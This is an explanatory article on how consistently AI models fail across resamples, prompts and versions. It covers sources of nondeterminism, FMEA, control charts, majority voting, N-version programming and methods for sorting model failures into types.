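# How consistently AI models fail across samples, prompts and versions

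## Failure rates, failure modes and the sources of variation

A large language model can give different answers to the same request, so a mistake may or may not recur on the next attempt. Failure consistency is the extent to which mistakes recur. Researchers study it by running a model repeatedly on the same material and examining which runs fail and how.

Suppose a company tries out two models, each of which copies the date, supplier and amount from the same 1,000 invoices into the accounts. Each gets 50 invoices wrong. The first model's errors are all on invoices from one supplier, which writes the year first. The model enters 26/03/04 as 26 March 2004 instead of 4 March 2026. It makes this mistake on every invoice from that supplier, so a second run will produce the same 50 wrong dates. The second model drops a digit from the amount on one invoice, picks the wrong currency on another,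 and mistakes the delivery address for the supplier's on a third. On a second run, it will make about 50 mistakes of this sort on other invoices.

Both models have a *failure rate* of 5%, which means that 5% of their runs fail, whatever the kind of failure. A *failure mode*, or failure type, is a kind of failure defined by what went wrong, such as a misread date or a dropped digit. The *failure mix* is the share of all failures that belongs to each type. The date-misreading model's failures are all misread dates, while the scattered model's failures are spread thinly over a dozen types. To find out whether a failure recurs on the same invoice, the company needs a *resample*, which is another run of the same model with the same settings and the same prompt (the text and images that the model receives). A prompt is a *steady failure* if the model fails on every resample, and an *intermittent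 failure* if it fails on only some.

Resampling quickly distinguishes the two models. If the scattered model has the same 5% chance of failing on every invoice, and each run is a fresh draw, then two runs will share an average of two or three failed invoices (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5). After ten runs, the scattered model will have failed at least once on about 400 of the 1,000 invoices (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.4), while the date-misreading model will have failed on the same 50 each time.

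Real models fail some prompts every time and others only some of the time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran 18 recent models six times on each of 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Their strictest score gives a model credit for a group of four similar prompts only if it gets every sampled run of all four right. On average, about half of what the models lost on that score came from prompts they failed all six times, and the other half from prompts they failed between one and five times. Six runs separate the two kinds of failure only roughly, because a model that fails a prompt nine times in ten will fail all six runs about half the time, and will then appear to fail that prompt every time.

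The number of failure modes a model has depends on how finely someone sorts its failures. Kelly and colleagues first sorted their 5,823 failed runs into four categories: wrong answers (95%), refusals (3%), runs that hit the length limit before reaching an answer (2%) and faults in the testing software (0.1%). Almost all the failures are of one type under this scheme, but they look more varied when the wrong answers are divided into miscounts, misjudged positions and other errors.

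### Where the variation comes from

With the same software, hardware and input, a model's calculation is ordinary arithmetic and gives the same result each time. Variation comes from outside the calculation. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort its sources into layers, from the choice of single words outward through the server, the context and the tools to the business process that depends on them.

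The innermost layer is sampling. At each step the model gives a raw score z to every *token* in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the distribution when it is high and sharpens it when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-support system with four possible next steps: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the same customer with the same message meets a flat denial about once in fifty runs. At temperature 0.5 the chance of a denial falls to about 0.1%, and at temperature 2 it rises to 8%.

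The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so a single different draw can change the rest of the answer. In a chat this may be a harmless change of phrasing, but it matters more when software acts on the output. A database query for customers whose status is "active" differs by only a few tokens from a query for "active" or "pending", but it returns a different list of people. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and anyone who controls the whole machine can fix the generator's starting value (the *seed*) and replay a run exactly. Some commercial services also offer a seed setting, but promise only a best effort at reproducing the output.

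Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate variation between samples, even though the software then always takes the highest-scoring token. Later work mostly relies on the explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025. He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

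The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. He showed that the order varies with the number of requests the server handles at once. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so a customer's answer depends very slightly on how busy the server is. Many people had instead attributed the differences to the parallel processors in a graphics chip, assuming that these add numbers in whatever order they happen to finish. He found that this is not the cause, at least for the calculations that a language model needs when it answers, because the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives identical bits a thousand times in a row.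 When He substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These routines are slower: in a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the ordinary software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for another serving program, based on the same work.

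Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one answer, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two texts diverged at that point. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One was a small reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers). When the software used a common 16-bit number format, this model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32 bits, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's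 standard deviation was about one point. Rounding also has an effect when sampling is on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that it noticeably shifts token probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly changes those near 0 or 1.

Outputs can differ in wording and still be correct. Feynman's birthplace can be given as either Queens or New York City, because Queens is in the city. But with *agents*, models that work through many steps with tools such as web browsers and databases, the differences do affect the score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a set of software-repair tasks and found that the success rate of a single pass had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points even at temperature zero.

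All of this happens with an unchanged prompt, but in daily use the prompt varies too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that books the right flight when one person asks for "Friday morning" but gets it wrong when another asks for "Friday AM". Even when the user types the same words, the model may receive different input, because the surrounding software adds earlier conversation, stored notes, search results and a list of available tools. If any of these has changed, a second run uses a different input, though it looks like a resample to the user.

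Tools and infrastructure also cause variation. An exchange-rate service may time out, or a database may start returning "Jan 15, 2025" instead of "2025-01-15". The computing resources available to the agent can matter too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-percentage-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources.

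Sometimes the provider changes which model answers a user's requests. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash before Kelly and colleagues began their evaluation, so they had to leave the older model out. Infrastructure faults can also affect a model's answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), users of Anthropic's Claude complained of degraded or inconsistent answers in August and early September 2025. Three separate faults in the company's infrastructure caused the problem, which looked at first like normal variation.

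### What "consistent" can mean

People who call a model's failures consistent may mean that it fails on the same inputs, that it fails in the same way, or that a failure in one run makes failure in another more likely. Researchers also define the word differently. Rabanser and colleagues give an agent full marks for "outcome consistency" on a task if it always passes or always fails, regardless of what went wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, use a much stricter definition. They call a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* only if 15 further samples all give the same answer in substance.

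The date-misreading model makes the same mistake on the same invoices, but a model can be consistent in one of these respects and not the other. Imagine a model that fails on the same 50 blurred scans in every run but enters a new wrong amount each time. A list of bad scans would catch every case. Whether it also fails in the same way depends, again, on how the failures are sorted, since "misread amount" covers all of them. Another model might occasionally leave out the last line of an invoice, on different invoices in each run. Nobody can list the bad invoices in advance, but a checker knows where on the page to look.

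Independence is the trickiest of the three. One run of the date-misreading model doesn't affect the next, but both runs fail on the same invoices because the cause is in the invoice. A manager who assumes the failures are independent will multiply 5% by 5% and expect two runs to fail together on one invoice in 400, when they will actually do so on one in 20.

The cause can also be outside the invoices. Suppose a model looks up currencies through an online service. It works perfectly for nineteen days, but on the twentieth the service breaks down and all 1,000 of that day's invoices fail. Averaged over the twenty days, the failure rate is again 5%, but resamples from any single day would either all succeed or all fail. This is a *shared-cause failure*, in which several components or runs fail together for one reason. Reliability engineers call it common-cause failure. The Claude faults of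 2025 are a real example of one cause producing many bad answers.

It is disputed which of the two original models the company should prefer. Rabanser and colleagues favour failures that fall on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, since a company can anticipate them and plan around them, here by sending one supplier's invoices to a clerk. But repeating the task doesn't remove such failures. If the company runs every invoice three times and takes the majority answer, the scattered model will get about 7 invoices wrong instead of 50, and probably fewer, since two of its wrong answers will seldom match. The date-misreading model will still get 50 wrong, because all three runs will give the same wrong answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling several answers from real models reduced the part of the error that varies between runs. Repeated errors are also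 hard to detect. Tan and colleagues tested a method that spots wrong answers by looking for disagreement between samples, and on self-consistent errors it did about as well as guessing, or worse.

The argument for the date-misreading model therefore depends on somebody noticing the pattern. Somebody probably would notice if an invoice from 2026 appeared to date from 2004. If the supplier had instead put the day before the month, many of the wrong dates would have looked plausible.

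## What a process gains from predictable failures

Software engineers are used to machines that do the same thing every time, but engineers in other fields plan for variation. *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development* (Fowler, 2025) mentions structural engineers, who build in a tolerance for factors they can't measure, and process engineers, who allow for people who "will sometimes be forgetful or careless". Fowler suggests that language models may put software engineers in the same position.

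A process engineer who expects clerks to sometimes forget an order number can change the form so that nobody can submit it without one. Rabanser and colleagues generalize this principle, preferring a system that fails in expected ways to one that "fails rarely but unpredictably", though in an appendix they say only that the predictable system is "often preferable". They take the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where analysts list the ways a reactor can fail and estimate the probability of each.

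The principle of preferring predictable failures is easy to accept when two models fail equally often. But it also favours predictable failures when they are more frequent. Whether that is right depends on how much more frequent they are and on what the company does about them.

Although nobody can predict which invoices the scattered model will get wrong tomorrow, its overall error rate is predictable. After watching it for a month, a company can expect it to get about 50 in every 1,000 wrong and budget for that.

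### Failure mode and effects analysis

Manufacturers use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) to plan for failures. A team goes through a process step by step and writes down how each step could fail (the failure mode), why (the cause) and what would follow (the effect). The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. *Severity* is how bad the effect would be, *occurrence* is how often the failure is likely to happen, and *detection* is how hard the failure is to catch.

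Under the older method, the team multiplied the scores to get a *risk priority number*, which could be the same for failures of very different severity. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a failure scores 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which gives 240. It seldom leaves the factory, but it can kill a customer when it does. A minor annoyance that scores 3, 8 and 10 also gets 240. The Automotive Industry Action Group, a North American standards body, advised against using the number as the main measure of risk in its 2008 manual (AIAG, 2008). In 2019 it published a joint handbook with its German counterpart, the VDA, which replaced the risk priority number with an *action priority* (VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). The team looks up the priority (high, medium or low) in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

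Quality Digest applies the new scores to a drill press that makes four holes in a metal flange. If the operator seats the flange badly, the holes end up in the wrong places. The factory had relied on the operator's vigilance, which scores 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection, with a high action priority. It then wired the three surfaces that the flange has to touch so the drill would start only if current flowed through all of them. The wiring cost about $25 in 1980s money, and flanges were no longer drilled while badly seated. The detection score fell from 8 to 2, but the action priority stayed high because operators would still seat the flange badly just as often and have to reposition it.

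Human inspection can't score better than 6 for detection in the handbook, however careful the inspector. This matters for AI because the usual safeguard is a person who reads the output. In *New Paper*, a summary of their research for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that tools get a reliability "discount" if somebody reviews their output. By the car industry's standards, that discount should be modest.

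A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) for the date-misreading model would be short because the model has only one failure mode. The failure happens often, is moderately severe (it could cause a late payment, for example), and is easy to detect once somebody writes a rule that compares the date on the invoice with the day it arrived.

A more accurate model might fail on only 2% of invoices, with its failures spread evenly over 20 types, so that each type occurs on one invoice in 1,000. A trial of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of missing any given type (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37), so about seven of the 20 will not appear. The team can work out some of the missing types and add them to the table, since any box on the form could contain a mistake, but a row that just says "amount wrong" gives the team very little to check for.

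### Control charts

Engineers mostly use FMEA at the planning stage. Once a process is running, they watch it with *control charts*, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. Each chart plots a measurement over time, with a centre line at its usual average and a limit on either side. When a point falls outside the limits, the engineers look for a cause.

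For a failure rate, Critical Manufacturing's *Fraction Defective (p)* gives the limits as

p̄ ± 3 √(p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

where p̄ is the average failure rate and n is the number of items in each sample. If a model fails on 5% of invoices and the company processes 1,000 a day, the limits are 2.9% and 7.1%. The company investigates if there are fewer than 30 failures in a day or more than 70. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* puts the risk of a false alarm with such limits at about 0.27% when the measurements follow a normal distribution, or roughly three days in 1,000.

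iSixSigma defines a process as in control when past experience shows, within limits, how it will vary. The scattered model meets that definition as long as its failure rate holds steady. Its failures are then predictable in aggregate, so a manager can plan staffing and refunds around them without knowing which invoices will fail.

Charting each type of failure separately can reveal changes that the total doesn't. Suppose a model makes about 48 date errors and two currency errors a day, and after an update the currency errors jump to 12. The total rises from 50 to 60, which is well inside its limits. But the upper limit for currency errors alone is about six, so 12 stands out on the first day.

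Separate charts work less well for the model with 20 types. Each type averages one failure a day, and its upper limit is just below four. Chance alone will produce four or more failures of a given type on about 2% of days, so with 20 charts the company will get at least one false alarm on about one day in three. NIST warns that rare defects cause this problem. When a sample contains 0.8 defects on average, the risk of crossing the upper limit by chance is 0.9%, not 0.1%. The company could widen the limits or combine several types on one chart, but it would then take longer to notice a real change.

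Repeated failures are also easier to monitor on a fixed set of test invoices. The date-misreading model gets the same 50 wrong on every run, so a 51st failure is worth investigating. The scattered model's count usually varies between about 36 and 64, so ten new failures could easily go unnoticed. The advantage is smaller in live use, where the number of invoices may also change. If the supplier sent twice as many in March as in February, the number of wrong dates would double without any change in the model.

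### Checks for a known failure

A company can use arithmetic to help decide whether to accept a higher failure rate in exchange for predictable failures. The date-misreading model fails on 5% of invoices, in one known way. If a check catches 95% of the wrong dates and a clerk corrects them, 0.25% of invoices remain wrong.

The model with 20 failure types fails 2% of the time before any checks, or 0.1% for each type. If the company writes three checks for it, each catching 95% of one type, they remove 3 × 0.1% × 0.95 = 0.285% and leave about 1.7%. So the other model, which failed two and a half times as often before the checks, now has about one-seventh as many uncaught errors.

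The general formula for what remains is

f × (1 − c × s)

where f is the failure rate, s is the share of failures that belong to a type with a check, and c is the share of those that the check catches. For the model with 20 types and three checks, s is 3/20, and the formula gives 0.8575 × f. That is less than 0.25% only if f is below about 0.29%. At its actual failure rate of 2%, the company would have to write checks for 19 of the 20 types before this model came out ahead.

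These figures support Rabanser and colleagues, but they also show that an unpredictable failure is better than a predictable one if it is rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues agree. In their summary, they consider the objection that people might tolerate completely unpredictable errors if the error rate were only 1%. They answer that, for high-stakes work without supervision, accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the nature of the failures stopped mattering. The break-even point in the invoice example is 99.7%, slightly below that range, though it would change with different assumptions.

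The comparison depends most on the assumption that the check catches 95% of the wrong dates. If it caught fewer than about 66%, the model with 20 types would do better. A rule that flags implausible dates could easily fall below that if the model's mistake were swapping the day and the month.

Which model does the checking also matters. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes a system in which a small, separately trained model checks a large model's work. When the large model checked its own answers instead, most of the rescues of wrong answers disappeared. A model that misreads a date may well misread it again when it checks its answer.

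The clerk also has to correct 47 or 48 of every 1,000 invoices from the date-misreading model, compared with about three from the other one. That is acceptable if a correction takes ten seconds. If each one requires a phone call to the supplier, the company may prefer to accept a few more errors. A company that won't build any checks should use the model that fails less.

### Repeating the task

Repeating runs helps more when a model's failures are unpredictable, as the majority vote on the invoices showed. If every item has an independent 10% chance of failing on each run, a majority vote over three runs is wrong at most 2.8% of the time. If instead 10% of the items fail every time and the rest never do, voting leaves the failure rate at 10%.

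Most models will be somewhere in between. If an item fails on a share p of runs, the chance that two or three runs out of three fail is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

The failure rate after voting is the average of 3p² − 2p³ over all the items. This assumes that the wrong answers coincide, so that two failed runs always outvote a correct one. The result can be very different for models with the same 10% failure rate:

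| How the failures fall | Failure rate after a majority of three |
|---|---|
| Every item fails on 10% of runs | 2.8% |
| 5% of items always fail; the others fail on about 5% of runs | 5.8% |
| 20% of items fail on half of runs; the others never fail | 10% |
| 10% of items always fail; the others never fail | 10% |
| 12.5% of items fail on 80% of runs; the others never fail | 11.2% |

In the last row, the company paid for three runs and got a worse result than from one, because when a model is wrong more often than it is right, the majority is wrong even more often. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect in small models on hard science questions, where voting lowered accuracy on most of the problems. The researchers tried to predict from a few samples which questions to vote on, using how far the samples agreed and how uncertain the model was about each token, but neither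 signal worked.

How often wrong answers match depends on the task and the model. Two runs that misread an amount may well produce different numbers. If a third run is correct, all three answers differ and there is no majority, so the company at least knows that something is wrong. Repetition can therefore expose even a steady failure, such as the blurred scans, which the model misreads on every run but with a different wrong amount each time.

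Wrong answers now seem to coincide more often. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models' answers with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, covering almost 75,000 samples, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This harmed voting less than it might have, because reasoning also left fewer questions on which the vote could make a difference. Giving more weight to answers in which the model seemed more confident did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

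Fowler recommends asking a model for any number at least three times to see how much the answers vary. This is sensible, takes little effort, and will reveal most intermittent failures. But if the model gives the same wrong number three times, the user may be more confident in that number than after asking once.

### Independent programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority output. The method assumes that the programs fail independently, in which case two will rarely be wrong on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

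Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

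Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, including two on which eight programs failed.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not when the computer keeps a limited number of digits. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. The students hadn't copied from each other but had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and programs from different universities shared failures too.

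Knight and Leveson also suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch random slips but miss shared misconceptions. If so, the better tested a program is, the less independent its remaining faults will be. Something similar could happen with language models as developers remove the easy errors, though the experiment can't settle that.

It was one experiment with short programs, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for software that must almost never fail,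 because failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests.

Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe use a second program only to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On the Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Such systems don't have to determine which program is right, but they can't detect an error if the programs all make the same mistake.

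The main objection to N-version programming used to be its cost, but language models have made extra versions cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Three runs of a single model have much more in common than Knight and Leveson's programs, which had 27 different authors.

### Voting on a million steps

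Yet voting can work remarkably well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of getting them all right without voting.

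Their system, MAKER, treats each move as a separate task. It gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks only for the next move and the resulting position. It keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

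With p at 99.9% and k at 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any error in the whole puzzle is around 0.1%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues ran the full puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, and it made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The calculation assumes that there are no moves the model nearly always gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move failed in both runs. This is good evidence that most of the errors were intermittent, but weaker evidence against rare exceptions. At an error rate of about one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, and a problem that affected one move in 100,000 would probably not appear.

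In the full run, a few moves were much more error-prone than the rest, for no apparent reason. One took 18 rounds of voting. The system got through them, but if the model had favoured a particular wrong answer 60% of the time on just one move, the correct answer would have had only a 23% chance of winning that vote, and the whole solution would probably have failed.

MAKER's repeated sampling also worked partly because some failures came with a recognisable warning sign. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that when the model's reasoning went wrong, it tended to produce very long or badly formatted responses. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system therefore discarded every response that was too long or badly formatted and sampled again. Long responses were rare, and discarding them hardly changed the overall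 error rate, but it did reduce the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. That number had been well above the one or two expected if errors were independent.

The puzzle is a favourable case because the prompt supplied the strategy, the moves are all much alike, and two answers either match exactly or don't. For harder tasks, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that one poor phrasing doesn't affect every vote. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites a counterargument that varying the prompt doesn't raise the ceiling on majority voting because the errors stay just as correlated.

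Some later work largely assumes that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also divides a task into small actions and votes on each, using several different models. It calculates that five voters that are each wrong 5% of the time will together be wrong only 0.11% of the time, and that 13 voters can reduce this to 3.4 errors per million. But if every voter gets the same 5% of actions wrong, voting won't reduce the error rate at all, so using several models helps only as far as they make different mistakes.

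*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models a vote among nine workers that normally make independent errors at a low rate, but occasionally a shared failure raises the error rate for all of them. Suppose the normal rate is 5%. Without shared failures, a majority of the nine is wrong about three times in 100,000. Now suppose that in one case in 100, every worker is 90% likely to be wrong. The majority is then wrong about 1% of the time, which is 300 times as often. Almost all the remaining errors come from the shared failures, and adding more workers won't remove them. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise concludes that when voters' errors are correlated, even an infinitely large committee keeps some of the error of a single member.

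### When the rare failure is the costly one

All of these calculations treat errors as equally bad. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. When the first fails, it misnames a folder or misplaces a file, which somebody corrects in a few seconds. The second has twice deleted shared documents permanently, so their failure rates are a poor basis for choosing between them.

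The severity of errors can reverse the result of the invoice comparison. If every error costs $20 to fix, the date-misreading model's 2.5 remaining errors per 1,000 invoices cost $50 after the checks, while the roughly 17 left by the model with 20 types of error cost $343. But if each wrong date leads to a $500 late-payment penalty and the other model's mistakes are spelling errors that cost $5 each, the date-misreading model costs $1,250 and the other costs $86, even though the company expected the wrong dates and caught 95% of them.

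A severe failure among the 20 types is more worrying. Suppose one type sends the payment to the wrong bank account once in 1,000 invoices, at an average loss of $5,000. This error costs more than all the others together. If the company knows about it, the first check should target it, and a check that catches 95% of these payments reduces the expected loss to $250 per 1,000 invoices. But there was a 37% chance that the error never appeared in the trial, in which case the company may have used its three checks on less serious errors, such as misspelled addresses.

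This seems to me the best reason to be wary of rare, unforeseen failures.

Unexpected failures needn't be worse than expected ones, but the process has no safeguards against them. Testing is of limited help, because rarer failures take more runs to find. Aviation regulators, for example, want catastrophic failures to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is far more hours than anyone can fly in testing.

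A company can still limit the damage from a failure it hasn't foreseen. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's customer service agent that is not allowed to refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval. The rule works whether the agent has misread the amount, misunderstood the policy or done something nobody has thought of. It does not help if the agent wrongly pays $40 to each of 10,000 customers.

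## Sorting failures into types and measuring their spread

The invoice comparison started from a known list of each model's failure types and how common each one was. To get that information, researchers have to read failed runs. They usually collect the failures, draw up a list of types, label each failure with a type, check whether someone else would choose the same labels, and then calculate how widely the failures are spread across the types. The calculation is easy, but the choices made before it can change the result by more than the real difference between two models.

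It is better to collect failures by drawing runs at random and marking them against known answers, because a file of customer complaints contains only the failures that customers noticed. It also helps to keep the whole output. A wrong total on an invoice may come from a misread figure or a mistake in the addition, and you can't tell which from the total alone.

### Lists made by people and lists made by models

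MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used hand-made list of failures in systems where several language models work together. Mert Cemri and colleagues published it in 2025. It sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: faults in the design of the system, misunderstandings between the agents, and poor checking of the result. The modes include repeating a step, losing the conversation history and ignoring what another agent has said. Cemri's team identified them by reading records of real runs, and did not claim that the list was complete.

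*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) draws fifteen failure modes from published research. Some name a cause, such as an ambiguous prompt, and others name a symptom, such as a false statement. If a model guesses what an unclear request means and then invents a fact to fit the guess, the failure belongs under both. Mixing causes and symptoms in one list makes it easier to blame the model's reasoning when the real problem was the prompt, a mistake that Vinay notes is common.

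Reading hundreds of runs by hand is slow, so some researchers have a model build the list of failure types. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) did this in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* with about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. For each failure, a model read the question, any reference answer and, where possible, correct answers from other models. It wrote down what a correct solution needed, compared the failed answer with those requirements, and gave the first major error a short label in its own words. A model then grouped the labels into categories, revised the categories with each new batch of labels, and finally assigned every label to a category. This produced 17 top-level types. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by missing elements, such as an unanswered part of the question.

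Ashury-Tahan and colleagues saw no overlaps among the 17 types, but the types as described could overlap. For example, "specification misinterpretation" includes badly formatted parameters, which could also count as a formatting error or as misuse of a tool.

A model can also create a list of failure types for one specific system. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) generate the types from the system's own runs, and four AI labellers then apply them to runs that were not used to generate them. *Cohen's kappa* measures the labellers' agreement. It is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If the average kappa is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels types and the labellers try again, for up to five rounds. On a collection of runs that experts had already labelled, the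 custom list matched the experts better than the collection's own hand-made list did, with a kappa of 0.68 against 0.52.

But custom lists are hard to compare. Cemri and colleagues made lists for six domains and found that two lists shared, on average, only 14% of their combined types. For example, two lists of 20 types each, with five in common, would overlap by about 14%.

A fixed list avoids this problem but may not fit the system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, do not occur in that setting, and some failures that do occur have no counterpart in MAST.

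The safest way to compare two models is probably to build one list of failure types from both models' failures and finalize it before counting. If each model has its own list, one model's failures may look more varied only because someone divided them into narrower types.

### One label or several

Many failed runs contain more than one mistake. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run because a failure can have several interacting causes. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues label only the first major error because it is likely to make later steps go wrong. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) uses the MAST list with one primary label for each failure and secondary labels for anything else that went wrong.

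If each failure gets a single label, the shares add up to 100%, but the rule for choosing the label can determine the result. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tested twelve models on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. An AI inspector looked for evidence of each failure type separately. In "compositional collapse", the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "reasoning drift", the early steps are correct but a later mistake spoils the rest. Half of the 1,546 failures had evidence of more than one type, nearly always these two.

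Beesetty's program gave each failure one label by testing for the types in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models when the program tested for it first, and drift was the most common in eleven when the program tested for drift first. Across all possible orders, the share of failures labelled collapse ranged from 26% to 76%, even though the transcripts and the inspector's findings did not change.

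Beesetty recommends reporting how many failures show evidence of each type, even if they also show evidence of others, because that number does not depend on the order. The shares then add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be used directly in the usual formulas for spread. One can instead give each failure a single label under two different rules, calculate the spread under each, and check whether the comparison between the models comes out the same way. This is simpler than treating every combination of labels as its own type, since 14 labels have more than 16,000 possible combinations.

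### Checking the labels

Kelly and colleagues' *Humanity's First Exam* used AI to label failures on a large scale. The 18 models gave 5,552 wrong answers on 385 of its prompts. There were 1,492 pairs of a prompt and a model that got it wrong at least once. For each pair, Claude Fable 5.2 read one wrong answer with the prompt, the correct answer and any image, then chose a main cause. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling and chose the same cause for 84% of the pairs (kappa 0.81). Claude attributed 73% of wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and Gemini attributed 72%. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

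The two judges agreed less about details. Claude labeled 40% of the pairs as near misses, in which the answer was off by one or had one wrong element, while Gemini labeled 32% that way. Both judges were also among the 18 models tested. Kelly and colleagues spot-checked the labels but did not have people label a sample independently.

The judges read only one answer from each pair, leaving about 4,000 wrong answers unread. Kelly and colleagues assumed that a model's other wrong answers to the same prompt had the same cause. This is reasonable for estimating the overall mix of causes, but the labels can't show whether a model fails on one prompt in the same way each time, because they are identical by assumption.

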